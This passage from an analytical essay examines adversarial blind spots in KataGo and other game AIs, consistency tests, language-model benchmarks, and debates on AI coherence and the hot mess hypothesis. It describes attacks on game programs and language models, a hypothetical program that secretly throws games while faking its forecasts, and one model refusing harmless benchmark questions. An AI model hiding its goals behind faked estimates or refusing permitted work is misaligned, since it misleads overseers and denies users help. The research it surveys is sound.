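The biggest recent change is KataGo's support for transformer networks. Its developers released version 1.17.0, the first official version to support them, on 29 July 2026. They describe the transformers as "stronger and more efficient than all the prior models" and plan to use them for self-play too. The small transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained was vulnerable to rings, so switching to transformers is unlikely to remove the blind spot by itself. But the new networks are much stronger, and there seems to be no published attack on them yet. The latest KataGo network with published results against a dedicated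 adversary dates from May 2024.

Ke Jie, who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, told viewers of a livestream in August 2026 that people can now beat the best Go programs by playing like a fool. The Chinese media account 三言财经 reported his remarks in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式：“装弱智”* (2026). According to Ke, researchers first used a very stupid program to beat a strong one, and then found that people could do the same with messy, senseless-looking moves, even after giving the program nine stones. He said such wins exploit a bug and don't reflect strength, and that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo had he known about the bug.

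Ke's post includes no game records and does not identify the program or version. The details closely match the 2023 attacks, including Pelrine's win after giving a KataGo-based bot nine stones, so he may have been describing those and not a recent test. His claim about AlphaGo is plausible because cyclic attacks have worked on several programs with similar designs, but outsiders cannot test it because DeepMind never released AlphaGo.

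## Whether other games and language models show similar blind spots

KataGo's failures would matter less outside Go if they were caused by something specific to the game. Other strong systems also make gross errors in rare situations, but few cases closely match KataGo's. A close match requires a strong system, an attacker who uses only legal moves or ordinary inputs, and a mistake that much weaker players avoid. In many published failures, the system was never very strong or the attacker changed the rules.

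### Fortresses in chess

The best chess programs, usually called engines, are far stronger than any person. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) estimates that the free engine Stockfish 17 has an Elo rating of about 3,000 when it searches 20 half-moves deep. Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, was rated 2,839 at the time. With that gap, Stockfish would take about 72% of the points against him, and it often searches deeper, which makes it stronger.

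Chess engines have long had trouble with fortresses, positions in which the weaker side has a defence the stronger side can never break. The physicist Roger Penrose composed an extreme example. Capital letters are White's king (K) and pawns (P), small letters are Black's pieces, and White is to move.

```
8  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
7  p  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
6  k  p  P  .  .  .  .  .
5  q  r  p  .  b  .  .  .
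4  r  p  P  .  .  b  .  .
3  p  P  .  .  .  .  b  .
2  P  .  .  .  K  .  .  .
1  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
   a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h
```

Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops against White's four pawns, but only the bishops can move. All three bishops travel on dark squares and White's pawns stand on light ones, so the bishops can never attack anything if White's king also stays on light squares. Once each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, White can claim a draw. White loses only by breaking the pawn wall, for example by capturing a rook with a pawn.

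A 2017 chess column in Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, notes that every engine rates this position as winning for Black, yet defends White's side flawlessly and draws. KataGo, by contrast, loses games because it misjudges rings, so the chess engines' absurd evaluation is not by itself the same kind of blind spot.

The same misjudgement can hurt the side that believes it is winning. In a 2008 blitz game, the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura locked the pawns against Rybka, then the leading engine, and shuffled his pieces. Rybka rated its position as better, gave up material to avoid a draw under the fifty-move rule, and lost. *10 Positions Chess Engines Just Don't Understand*, an article on Chess.com, describes a related trap from a game between two grandmasters. László Hazai offered his queen and Arshak Petrosian took it, but the extra material was useless in a closed position.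 According to the article, a typical engine would take the queen too.

Search helps little here, for much the same reason as with rings. *Generalisation isn't actually that important*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes an engine that rated a drawn position as clearly winning until its search could reach the fifty-move draw. Nothing in the moves before that point contradicts the evaluation.

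### Training a program on fortresses

In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues tested whether training could remove this weakness. They retrained AlphaZero for chess and gave it 53 fortresses and positions like Penrose's, most of which people can solve. The program searched a million positions for each. The set mainly measures whether the program recognises a position's true value, so it can fail without choosing a losing move. In Penrose's original position, however, the policy network gave every legal move, including the losing ones, about the same probability.

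| How AlphaZero trained | Positions solved |
|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 3.64% |
| Self-play starting from the test positions | 96.23% |
| Self-play from a random part of the set, tested on the rest | 88.24% |
| Self-play from one Penrose position, tested on another | 11.76% |

The program learned the solutions on its own once its games started from the right positions, which suggests that ordinary self-play had never reached those positions. But training on one Penrose position helped it little with others, much as KataGo's ring training carried over poorly to new rings. These runs used a training setup that takes less compute and produces a weaker player, so the exact percentages may not hold for the full program.

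Zahavy and colleagues also trained a team of up to ten players inside a single network and rewarded most of them for placing their pieces differently from the others. The team solved significantly more puzzles than AlphaZero and was about 50 Elo points stronger when it could choose which player to use in each opening. These results give some support to training a varied population, though nobody has tested this approach against ring attacks in Go.

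The puzzle composers could set up the board as they liked, while KataGo's adversary could not. An opponent in a real game has to steer the engine into a fortress from the normal starting position. Nakamura did this against a 2008 engine, but nobody appears to have published an adversary that regularly does it to a current one. Chess engines misjudge some positions that people understand, but it is unknown how much an opponent could gain from this.

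### Different answers to the same position

A tester can also find errors without knowing the right answer. If a chess position has no pawns and no castling rights, rotating or reflecting the board cannot change who is winning, so an engine that evaluates the two boards differently must be wrong about at least one. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied this idea to Leela Chess Zero, an open engine modelled on AlphaZero. For each evaluation, Leela examined 400 positions, enough for superhuman play, and gave a score from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).

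Leela was consistent most of the time. In 200,000 artificial positions without pawns, its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of cases, or about 180 positions. Some of these boards would hardly ever occur in play, so the errors are weak evidence of how Leela plays real games. A check on 400,000 positions from real games provides better evidence. Leela's rating should barely change after its own recommended move, but it changed by more than 0.5 in about 120 of these positions. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it gave Black no chance, because the move was a blunder that allowed White to force checkmate. A chess novice could see that the two estimates conflict.

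Eight times as much search reduced these failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. If that trend continued, cutting failures a hundredfold would take 160 to 6,000 times as much search. A genetic algorithm that looked for serious failures by repeatedly altering the positions that produced Leela's largest discrepancies found up to nine times as many large discrepancies as random sampling did.

In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) give good reason to be cautious about such results. They repeated an earlier study that had found many inconsistencies in Stockfish when it searched only 10 half-moves deep. When they added 21,000 positions from online games and doubled the search depth, most of the large discrepancies disappeared. In a sample of 200 realistic positions, Stockfish always became consistent if it searched deeply enough.

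They traced most of the remaining differences to the order in which Stockfish lists the legal moves. Rotating the board changes this order and therefore which lines the search explores first. They call this "not a bug, but a feature". The difference can still matter at depths that people use. At depth 20, Stockfish gave White a slight advantage in one position from a Carlsen game, but gave the same side a decisive advantage after the colours were swapped.

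Consistency checks also miss the kind of error that matters most here, because a blind spot can be consistent. Although an inconsistency proves that an error exists, an engine that wrongly rates Penrose's position as lost for White, and rates its mirror image as lost too, passes the test.

### StarCraft II and Dota 2

In January 2019, DeepMind released recordings in which AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II, won all ten games against two professionals. One of them, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, then beat it in a live game. He kept flying a transport with two strong units into AlphaStar's base and pulling it out again. Each time, AlphaStar turned its whole army around to chase the transport, which gave MaNa time to build a larger army.

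The tactic was legal, and a competent amateur would have left some defenders at their base. But this was one game, and this version of AlphaStar, unlike the earlier one, had to move a camera around the map as a person does. It had also trained for less time. The camera change may explain part of the failure. DeepMind trained a later version in a league that included exploiters, agents whose only task was to find weaknesses in the main agents. That version ranked above 99.8% of human players but was not clearly superhuman.

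A 2017 program from OpenAI is a closer match to KataGo. It played a one-against-one form of the battle game Dota 2 and beat several top professionals. Within days, ordinary players had found ways to beat it. In one, the player lured away the game-controlled foot soldiers on the program's side just after they appeared, so that dozens of them chased the player around the map. With them gone, the soldiers on the player's side gradually destroyed the program's tower. The players used only legal moves, and a beginner would have noticed that something was wrong.

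Its successor, OpenAI Five, played the full team game with a limited choice of characters. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions 2–0. OpenAI then let the public play it for a few days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, losing 42 games to 29 teams. This suggests an exploit was much harder to find than in the one-on-one program, but the public teams had only a few days and no trained adversary to learn from.

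### Why poker is different

Poker has the best examples of programs with good worst-case performance, because their developers aimed for an equilibrium from the start. The usual method is counterfactual regret minimisation, in which the program plays against itself and records, at every decision, how much better each alternative would have done. It then chooses the alternatives that would have done better more often. As in fictitious play, the average of its strategies approaches an equilibrium.

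The basic method works through every decision in the game, including those that no good player would ever face. KataGo trains on such situations only if they happen to come up. In 2015, researchers at the University of Alberta used a version of the method to produce Cepheus, a program for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. Even a perfect opponent would win less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand from Cepheus, so it can't have a hidden weakness comparable to KataGo's.

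The protection covers only the game for which the program found its equilibrium. When players can bet any amount, the game is far too large to solve exactly, so developers solve a simplified version with a few bet sizes, which makes attacks like those on Slumbot possible. Libratus, which beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands in 2017, had a further defence because its strategy changed during the match. The professionals met every evening to look for weaknesses, while Libratus spent the night computing better responses to the bet sizes they had used most.

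Go has far too many positions for a program to visit them all, so developers of Go programs cannot use Cepheus's method. But poker shows that a superhuman program need not be vulnerable to odd tactics. Its vulnerability depends on whether its developers made it safe in situations that good players avoid.

### Recent attacks on self-play agents

Some newer attacks rely on powers that no opponent has in a normal game. Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, trained an adversary to delete some of the victim's legal actions before the victim chose. In a simplified poker game with 40 cards, the victim lost an average of 0.09 points per hand normally, 0.63 when the deletions were random and 3.00 when the adversary selected them. Further training under the same restrictions did not help the victim recover.

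This is not a blind spot. Even a perfect player does badly if someone takes away the best option at every important moment, so the losses do not show that the victim misjudged anything. Equilibrium methods offer no direct protection because, as Kujur points out, they assume fixed rules, and the program would have to train again on the altered game. The victims were also small learning programs that were not claimed to be superhuman.

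TiZero is a leading program for a simulated football game, though not necessarily superhuman. Samvelyan searched for its weaknesses by varying the starting situation. The search divided the pitch into 160 areas and kept a collection of difficult situations for each area the ball could start in. It altered these situations a little at a time and kept the versions in which TiZero did worst compared with other programs. One weakness involved the offside rule. The situations were legal, but the search set them up directly and did not have to reach them through play.

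Cooperative games need a different method, because an adversary that wants its partner to fail can refuse to help. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this self-sabotage. It reveals nothing about the partner, since no partner could do well. They therefore require the adversary's strategy to be a best response to at least one strategy that a partner might follow, which restricts the search to reasonable behaviour that the victim fails to handle. The requirement changes nothing in Go, because beating the victim is already a best response to it.

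They also explain why the problem may be worse in cooperative games. Copies of a program at least try to exploit each other when they compete, but when they cooperate, each avoids the other's weaknesses because exposing them would hurt both. An assistant that had practised only with copies of itself could therefore be brittle with unfamiliar partners, even if nobody was attacking it.

### The step to language models

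Language models differ from game programs in ways that might protect them. KataGo can only apply its network and search. It cannot recall that Go programs misjudge circular groups, recognize one on the board and then count its liberties one by one. A language model can do something like this in writing, and a user can warn it about a known weakness. Language models are also trained on text about an enormous range of situations, while KataGo was trained mostly on games between copies of itself.

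The training of language models does not guarantee good worst-case performance. A model first learns to predict text, then learns from rewards for good answers. Both stages improve average results over the training examples. If a kind of question makes up one example in a million, the model can get it wrong every time with almost no effect on the average. An attacker also has more freedom than in Go, where every move must be legal, because users can give a language model any text and often any image.

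*Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested how six language models evaluate chess positions. GPT-5.1 gave similar evaluations 97.4% of the time when shown the same position in two formats, but for only 14 of 500 pairs when positions without pawns were rotated. The models often rejected rotated positions as illegal, in many cases for supposedly containing two kings of the same colour. Five of the six models answered without extended reasoning, and their evaluations were poor even on ordinary positions. The failures therefore reflect a general weakness at reading chess notation rather than a blind spot in a superhuman skill. They still show that a model can pass one consistency check and fail another almost completely.

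Telling a model about a weakness has had mixed results. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the probabilities of future events, and its answers to a question and to the opposite question seriously conflicted in 10.9% of cases. When they told it to consider both questions together, that rate fell to 2.9%, but conflicts between its answers to differently worded versions of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. GPT-4 is now a very old model, and the rise may be partly chance.

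### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four. Each family repeats the same task with different names, layout or other details. Each model answered every question six times.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% on a stricter score, which is the chance that all 16 answers are right when the researchers draw four of a model's six answers to each of the four questions in a family.

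One mistake lowers the stricter score sharply. If a model gives 23 correct answers out of 24 in a family, the family scores 33%, because only 5 of the 15 ways to draw four answers to the question with the mistake leave out the wrong answer.

A low score can therefore mean either that a model slips occasionally or that it always fails on certain questions, and only the second resembles a blind spot. Across all 18 models, the two kinds of failure each account for about half of the shortfall. For the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly all of the shortfall comes from questions it always fails. Astra was right 97.8% of the time. If its mistakes were scattered at random, it would get all 16 answers to a question right only about 70% of the time, but it did so 92.4% of the time. Allowing it four tries at each question raised its success rate by only 0.1 percentage points. It seems to have failed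 about a dozen questions almost every time and to have been nearly perfect on the rest.

Different companies' models also failed on the same questions. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. The other three questions in the family produced 11 wrong answers in total. This resembles what David Wu found when he showed positions with rings to several Go programs. In 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question and overlooked a changed detail, such as an altered key condition in a well-known riddle. KataGo's errors may also come from a shortcut that works in common cases but fails in rare ones.

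However, a single person answered 90.8% of the 136 original questions correctly, less than the best models, so people compare less well with models than the paper's title suggests. Kelly and colleagues attribute people's errors to slips, but they did not ask people to answer repeatedly. People did best on questions about images, where the models did worst.

The exam does not measure resistance to attack either. The researchers selected questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the failure rates are higher than in everyday use. But nobody searched for questions that the tested models in particular would get wrong, and 16 of those models came out after the questions were finished, so a dedicated attacker would probably find more failures.

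### Larger models and longer reasoning

Larger models did better on the whole. Companies seldom publish the size of their models, but they sell them in tiers. On the strict score, OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna got 25.6% and its large GPT-6 Astra got 83.4%. But Google's Gemini 4 Neon beat the company's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did worse than the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5, largely because Opus refused to answer some harmless questions.

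The effect of longer reasoning varied much more. These are the strict scores at the lowest and highest reasoning settings that Kelly and colleagues used for each model:

| Model | Lowest setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 74.3% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 86.8% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 63.1% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35.3% | 67.6% |

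Reasoning helped mainly with text and symbols. With reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's score on mathematical and rule-following questions rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its score on questions about images rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. A model that miscounts the objects in a picture will usually reason from the wrong number, much as KataGo's search builds on its network's misjudgement of a ring of stones.

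Experiments with real attackers have had similarly mixed results. In early 2025, OpenAI attacked its reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini and found that many attacks almost stopped working when the models had more time to reason, even without training against those attacks. Some requests that exploited ambiguities in the rules still worked, and an attacker could sometimes make a model reason less or reason unproductively. FAR AI found that larger language models were not reliably more robust by virtue of size alone. Larger models gained more from adversarial training, but extra compute still helped the attacker more than the defender.

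The evidence therefore gives reason to hope that scale and reasoning will reduce failures, especially those a model can catch by checking its work, but much less reason to expect them to remove every blind spot.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the gaps nobody has found

Some apparent gaps close quickly. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions where the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People could solve all of them, while the most capable models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup. Zvi Mowshowitz reported these results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both 2026).

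This seriously undermines the view that the March scores proved language models cannot handle unfamiliar situations. The same model's score also changed by almost 30 points with the setup, which shows how much a measured weakness can depend on the test. Humanity's First Exam provides similar evidence. Its questions had all caused trouble for models from the first half of 2026, and most were never public, yet by November the best models answered nearly all of them correctly. General progress can evidently remove weaknesses that nobody trained a model to fix.

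However, a known weakness is a poor guide to unknown ones. Developers can measure and work on a weakness once a benchmark makes it public. KataGo's developers likewise trained it to resist every ring attack they knew about, but new ones kept appearing.

Ordinary testing also provides little information about rare situations. If a model answers 544 randomly chosen questions without a mistake, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.5%. Large rings that are not already safe arise in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary Go games, so someone who watched 1,000 games would have at least a 37% chance of never seeing one. The adversary produced a ring in nearly every game because its strategy was to create one. A blind spot's rarity in ordinary use therefore offers no protection once an attacker knows about it.

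## What the blind spots say about coherence

Some arguments about advanced AI assume that a very capable system will pursue its goals coherently. KataGo beats professionals but can lose a large ring of stones that a beginner would have saved. This doesn't necessarily count against the assumption, because a system can be coherent in its goals, its abilities or its beliefs, and the Go results have different implications for each.

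### Goals, abilities and beliefs

Goal coherence is how well a system's behaviour fits the pursuit of one stable objective. Capability coherence is how evenly its competence holds across the situations in its domain. A chess player who always tries to win but cannot play endgames has high goal coherence and low capability coherence. The reverse is true of a player who is brilliant in every kind of position but tries to win some games and lose others on a whim.

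A program's beliefs here are the estimates it computes, and they are consistent if they agree with each other. Leela Chess Zero's beliefs were inconsistent when it recommended a move and then rated the resulting position as lost. A program's beliefs can also be consistent but all wrong, and it can pursue one fixed goal using conflicting estimates.

KataGo's goal coherence seems to be high even in the games it loses to rings. Its search favours moves with a high estimated chance of winning, whether or not there is a ring on the board, but in these games the estimate is wrong. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's predictions with the results of its games against the cyclic adversary. In games the adversary won, the predictions were much worse than in self-play for most of the game, and approached the self-play level only about 40 to 50 moves from the end.

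KataGo's moves make sense given its estimates. A player who is 99% sure of winning has no reason to defend a group that looks safe. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes KataGo playing elsewhere, often with the small, slack moves that AlphaGo made when it rated itself far ahead, while the attacker closes in.

The system's beliefs are less consistent than its aim, since its estimated chance of winning sometimes swings from above 90% to below 1% and back within a few moves. Its capability coherence is clearly low.

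### A mistaken program and one that throws games

A program's moves alone do not prove that it lost because it misjudged the position. Two Go programs could play equally well until a large ring appears, then both leave it undefended and lose. One has the goal of winning but wrongly rates the ring as safe. The other rates the ring correctly but has somehow acquired the goal of losing whenever one appears. An observer with only the game records could not tell them apart.

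The win prediction is weaker evidence than it looks for telling the mistaken program from the game-throwing one. The mistaken program should predict a win until shortly before the capture, as KataGo does, while the game-throwing program should predict a loss. But KataGo's search favors positions to which its network assigns high values, so a network could steer the search into lost positions by assigning them high values. Those values would express a preference for losing, but they would look exactly like overconfident forecasts.

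KataGo's forecast of who will own each point at the end of the game is more useful, because it does not affect play. A program that was throwing the game would not need to get this forecast wrong. Ju and colleagues found that their convolutional network was often confidently wrong about who would own the stones in a ring. Their network was not KataGo's and was trained on human games, but the result is what one would expect from a mistaken program rather than one throwing the game.

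Extra search gives stronger evidence that KataGo's objective is to win. It makes a program's estimates more accurate without changing its objective, so a program whose objective was to lose would get better at losing. KataGo instead beats the adversary more often when it searches more. It also wins easily when the capture fails, although a program whose objective was to lose could have lost those games by playing badly elsewhere on the board.

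Researchers can also look for the relevant knowledge inside a network. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses how they did this with a network that predicts the next move in a board game from a list of earlier moves. They trained a probe, a small separate predictor, to reconstruct the board from the network's activations. Similar probes failed on a network with random weights, so the information came from training, not the network's design.

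A successful probe shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers can alter the activations to represent a different board while leaving the input unchanged. If the predicted moves change to fit the altered board, the network is very probably using that information.

The same method could distinguish the two Go programs. In the game-throwing program, a probe should find a signal that the ring is in danger, and changing that signal should change the program's moves. In the mistaken program, the signal should be missing or wrong. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo's activations change when a ring is broken, but this does not show whether any of those activations represent danger.

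How a program responds to correction also helps show whether it has an unusual goal or lacks a skill. Improvement alone proves little, because training can change either. The game-throwing program can already defend every kind of ring, so removing its unusual goal should fix its play against all of them at once. KataGo improved gradually and unevenly, which looks more like acquiring a skill. Two months after ring training began, David Wu wrote in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo's predictions were still getting better with each new network, and that some kinds of ring seemed harder to learn than others.

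A sufficiently deceptive program could fake its forecasts and its slow progress too, and then only an examination of its internal workings would reveal the deception. But there is no reason to suspect KataGo of this, because nothing in its training rewarded it for losing.

### Strong results without robust concepts

KataGo's mistaken estimates are more interesting because they concern something so basic. They support a general argument about what high performance requires:

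1. KataGo plays ordinary Go better than any person.
2. Whether a group of stones is safe is one of the basic concepts of Go.
3. A player with a robust grasp of a concept applies it correctly in unusual cases that are no harder than ordinary ones.
4. KataGo confidently misjudges the safety of large rings, which amateurs judge correctly.
5. A system can therefore achieve superhuman results without a robust grasp of a basic concept in its domain.

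Few people dispute the first two premises. In *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, the author recalls that much of learning Go was learning to recognise liberties, live groups and dead groups. Because Go has few concepts, the author had been "utterly certain" that AlphaGo and its successors would have learned these robustly.

Premise 4 is also well supported. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, an amateur can defend against these attacks virtually 100% of the time. Tseng and colleagues go further, saying that the programs "fail to represent a feature" that amateurs easily learn, the circular shape. This may be slightly too strong, since the network's activations respond to whether a ring is closed. The network may represent the shape but evaluate it incorrectly.

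The third premise is the most debatable. People misjudge the length of lines in optical illusions, but we don't conclude that they lack the concept of length, because they can measure the lines and correct themselves. KataGo may likewise have a concept of safety and be subject to a similar illusion. However, it has no independent way to correct itself, because its search is the only check on its network's initial evaluation, and the search relies on the same network.

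A comment on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a 2023 summary written by the researchers who found the attacks, makes this point with simple theorems of Go. Suppose two groups are racing to capture each other, one with 23 liberties and the other with 22. If they share no liberties and neither can gain any, the group with 23 wins. A person can work this out without imagining all the moves. The commenter writes that strong programs, which one might have expected to have learned such theorems too, may only be good at "faking it, most of the time".

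That goes further than the evidence. KataGo handles most ordinary races well, including ones it has never seen, so it has learned something much more general than a list of positions. The argument shows that a system can get good results despite a serious flaw in one basic concept. It doesn't show that a system could do without sound concepts altogether, since a Go program that misjudged ordinary groups would lose even to weak players.

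Robustness may also require a larger network. Another commenter on the 2023 summary cites theoretical work suggesting that a network needs many more parameters to be robust than to perform well. KataGo has roughly 0.1 billion parameters, and removing most such weaknesses might take about 100 billion, based on a rough analogy with image recognition. The estimate is speculative, but it is one reason to think superhuman results could arrive long before robust concepts.

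### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Some people hope that advanced AI systems will think in concepts that humans share, which would make those systems easier to understand and instruct. The researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect this. He describes an abstraction as a summary of the information about one part of the world that matters far away from it. In Go, for example, whether a group of stones will live matters to most of the board, but its exact arrangement matters only nearby. The hypothesis is that most human concepts are such summaries, and that a wide range of minds and learning systems will arrive at approximately the same ones.

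Go should be a favourable case for the natural abstraction hypothesis, since its rules are simple and its concepts are sharply defined. A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* called KataGo's failure "a pretty big strike" against the hypothesis. The commenter argued that natural abstractions, if they exist, should act as attractors, so that a learner that gets close to one is drawn the rest of the way. KataGo instead settled on a concept "arbitrarily close to, and yet distinct from" the real one. The two concepts agree almost everywhere in normal play, but the difference allows a winning strategy that even weak players can carry out.

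Wu replied that there may be two simple concepts. The number of different empty points next to a group is mathematically neater, but the running total along the stones is easier for a network. Ordinary games hardly distinguish the two, so a small difference in difficulty could determine which one a network learns. On this view, KataGo learned the running total, which is a natural concept but incorrect here.

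Others answered that a rule that works in more than 99.9% of games is nearly the right concept, and that training for robustness would probably bring it closer. The attack offers some support for this, because people can explain it in terms of groups, liberties and captures, and learn to use it themselves. They couldn't do that if KataGo had lost to unremarkable moves with no pattern that anyone could describe.

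How accurate a nearly right rule is depends on who chooses the positions. KataGo's rule is accurate over ordinary games but fails in almost every game the adversary plays. Wentworth's hypothesis is only that systems reach *approximately* the same concepts, so a rare exception doesn't refute it. KataGo is stronger evidence against the stricter version, in which a learner that comes close to a concept must converge on it completely. Anyone who hopes to rely on shared concepts when an adversary is looking for the differences would need that stricter version to be true.

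*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that learning systems may develop similar concepts when their training is similar, just as sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes under similar pressures. This weaker claim fits the Go results better. The agreement between systems can be real and useful but disappear when the training or the design changes. Several Go programs built by different people converged on the same mistaken concept of safety, which differs from the human one. The Go results give less support to the essay's warning about changes of design, because replacing the convolutional network with a transformer left the mistake in place. Similar training games may have mattered more than similar design.

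### The hot mess hypothesis

Besides the natural abstraction debate about what systems learn, there is a separate debate about whether their behaviour will serve any consistent goal. The usual story of a misaligned superintelligence assumes that it will pursue its goals far more single-mindedly than people do. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine learning researcher, doubted this because humans, the most intelligent animals, constantly change their goals and undermine their own plans. He proposed the "hot mess" hypothesis, that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be.

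To test it, he recruited 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had worked in both neuroscience and machine learning. Some of them listed 60 machine learning models, animals and other organisms, well-known people, and organisations. Five ranked the whole list by intelligence and six others ranked it by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. Within each category, the entities that the first group ranked as more intelligent tended to rank as less coherent with the second.

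Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot study and cautions that the raters were few, had similar backgrounds, and disagreed widely about coherence. They may also have rated intelligent entities as incoherent because the plans of such entities are harder to understand.

The question combined three ideas: how well a single fixed utility function (a fixed score for every outcome) explains an entity's behaviour, how well its behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far it avoids undermining itself. A commenter on a later critique pointed out that an agent with many complicated goals could do badly on the first and still pursue all its goals effectively. A thermostat has a simpler goal than Google, but that hardly makes it better at achieving its goal. A reply to *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the version of Sohl-Dickstein's essay on the forum LessWrong, likewise argues that an agent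 can become more dangerous without becoming more coherent.

KataGo would score highly on all three parts of the question, since the goal of winning explains nearly all its moves if we allow for mistaken estimates. But Sohl-Dickstein also suggested measuring how well a model's performance holds up when the task changes slightly, as a more objective test for future studies. This is close to capability coherence, and KataGo would do badly on it. Someone using this measure could mistake a gap in KataGo's ability for an unstable goal.

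### Measuring incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the raters' opinions with a measurement. The group, which included Sohl-Dickstein, gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 for a model that always gives the same wrong answer and 1 for a model whose answers vary but are correct on average.

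They tested 2025 models (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family) on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each question. The clearest result was that the variance share rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took, partly because harder questions need more reasoning. But the pattern also held between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate.

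The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models had a lower variance share on easy questions and a similar or higher one on the hardest, where the trend was noisy. The group also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that minimizes a mathematical function step by step. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers interpret this to mean that the networks learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably.

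Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper concluded that failures of future AI systems may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. A 2026 essay, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper's measure of incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, has little to do with what people normally mean by the word. By this measure, a nearly perfect model can be highly incoherent because its few remaining errors are scattered, while a rock is perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing. A commenter adds that good players of some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, must vary their moves at random, so variation can be part of an excellent strategy.

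One of the researchers accepted part of this criticism and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent.

### Why KataGo's failure is bias

We can use the same formula to classify KataGo's losses to the cyclic adversary. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the target is 1, because a superhuman program should beat a beginner-level opponent. If KataGo loses 97.3% of its games, its average result is 0.027. The squared bias is 0.973², or 0.947, and the variance is 0.973 × 0.027, or 0.026.

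| KataGo's visits per move | Total error | Bias² | Variance | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.947 | 0.026 | 2.7% |
| 1 million | 0.820 | 0.672 | 0.148 | 18% |
| 10 million | 0.720 | 0.518 | 0.202 | 28% |

Bias accounts for most of the error at every setting. Variance's share of the error rises with more search, but only because KataGo sometimes escapes, so a higher share here goes with better play. This supports the critics' point that the share alone is weak evidence of whether a system is getting better or worse.

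Averaging also helps distinguish bias from variance. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. KataGo's search averages thousands of evaluations before every move, yet the ring error mostly remains.

A blind spot can still look like random error to a tester who does not know which situations to test separately. Suppose one game in 1,000 has a large ring, and a program loses all of those games and wins the rest. A tester who treats all the games as one task will see a loss rate of 0.1% and attribute 99.9% of the error to variance, but testing the ring games separately would show that all of the error is bias.

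KataGo's failure is highly repeatable, which makes it the opposite of a hot mess. Hägele and colleagues associate failures dominated by bias with systematic misalignment, meaning the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective. KataGo is a clear exception because it fails consistently while pursuing the right objective. The critical essay makes the necessary distinction between bias from a lack of ability and bias from a lack of propensity, which is a system's inclination to do what its developers intended.

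Hägele and colleagues further divide bias into two parts: the gap between a model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. KataGo's ring error belongs to the first part, because its training rewarded winning and the error makes it lose. A program that had acquired a goal of its own would have the same kind of gap, so telling the mistaken program from the game-throwing one still takes evidence about forecasts, search and internal activations.

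One commenter defended the measurements by arguing that a capable system with a wrong goal should fail consistently, so scattered errors are some evidence against such a goal. This is reasonable, but consistent errors do not establish that a system has a wrong goal. They can also come from a gap in competence, and the evidence firmly supports that explanation for KataGo.

### Whether "superhuman" is the right word

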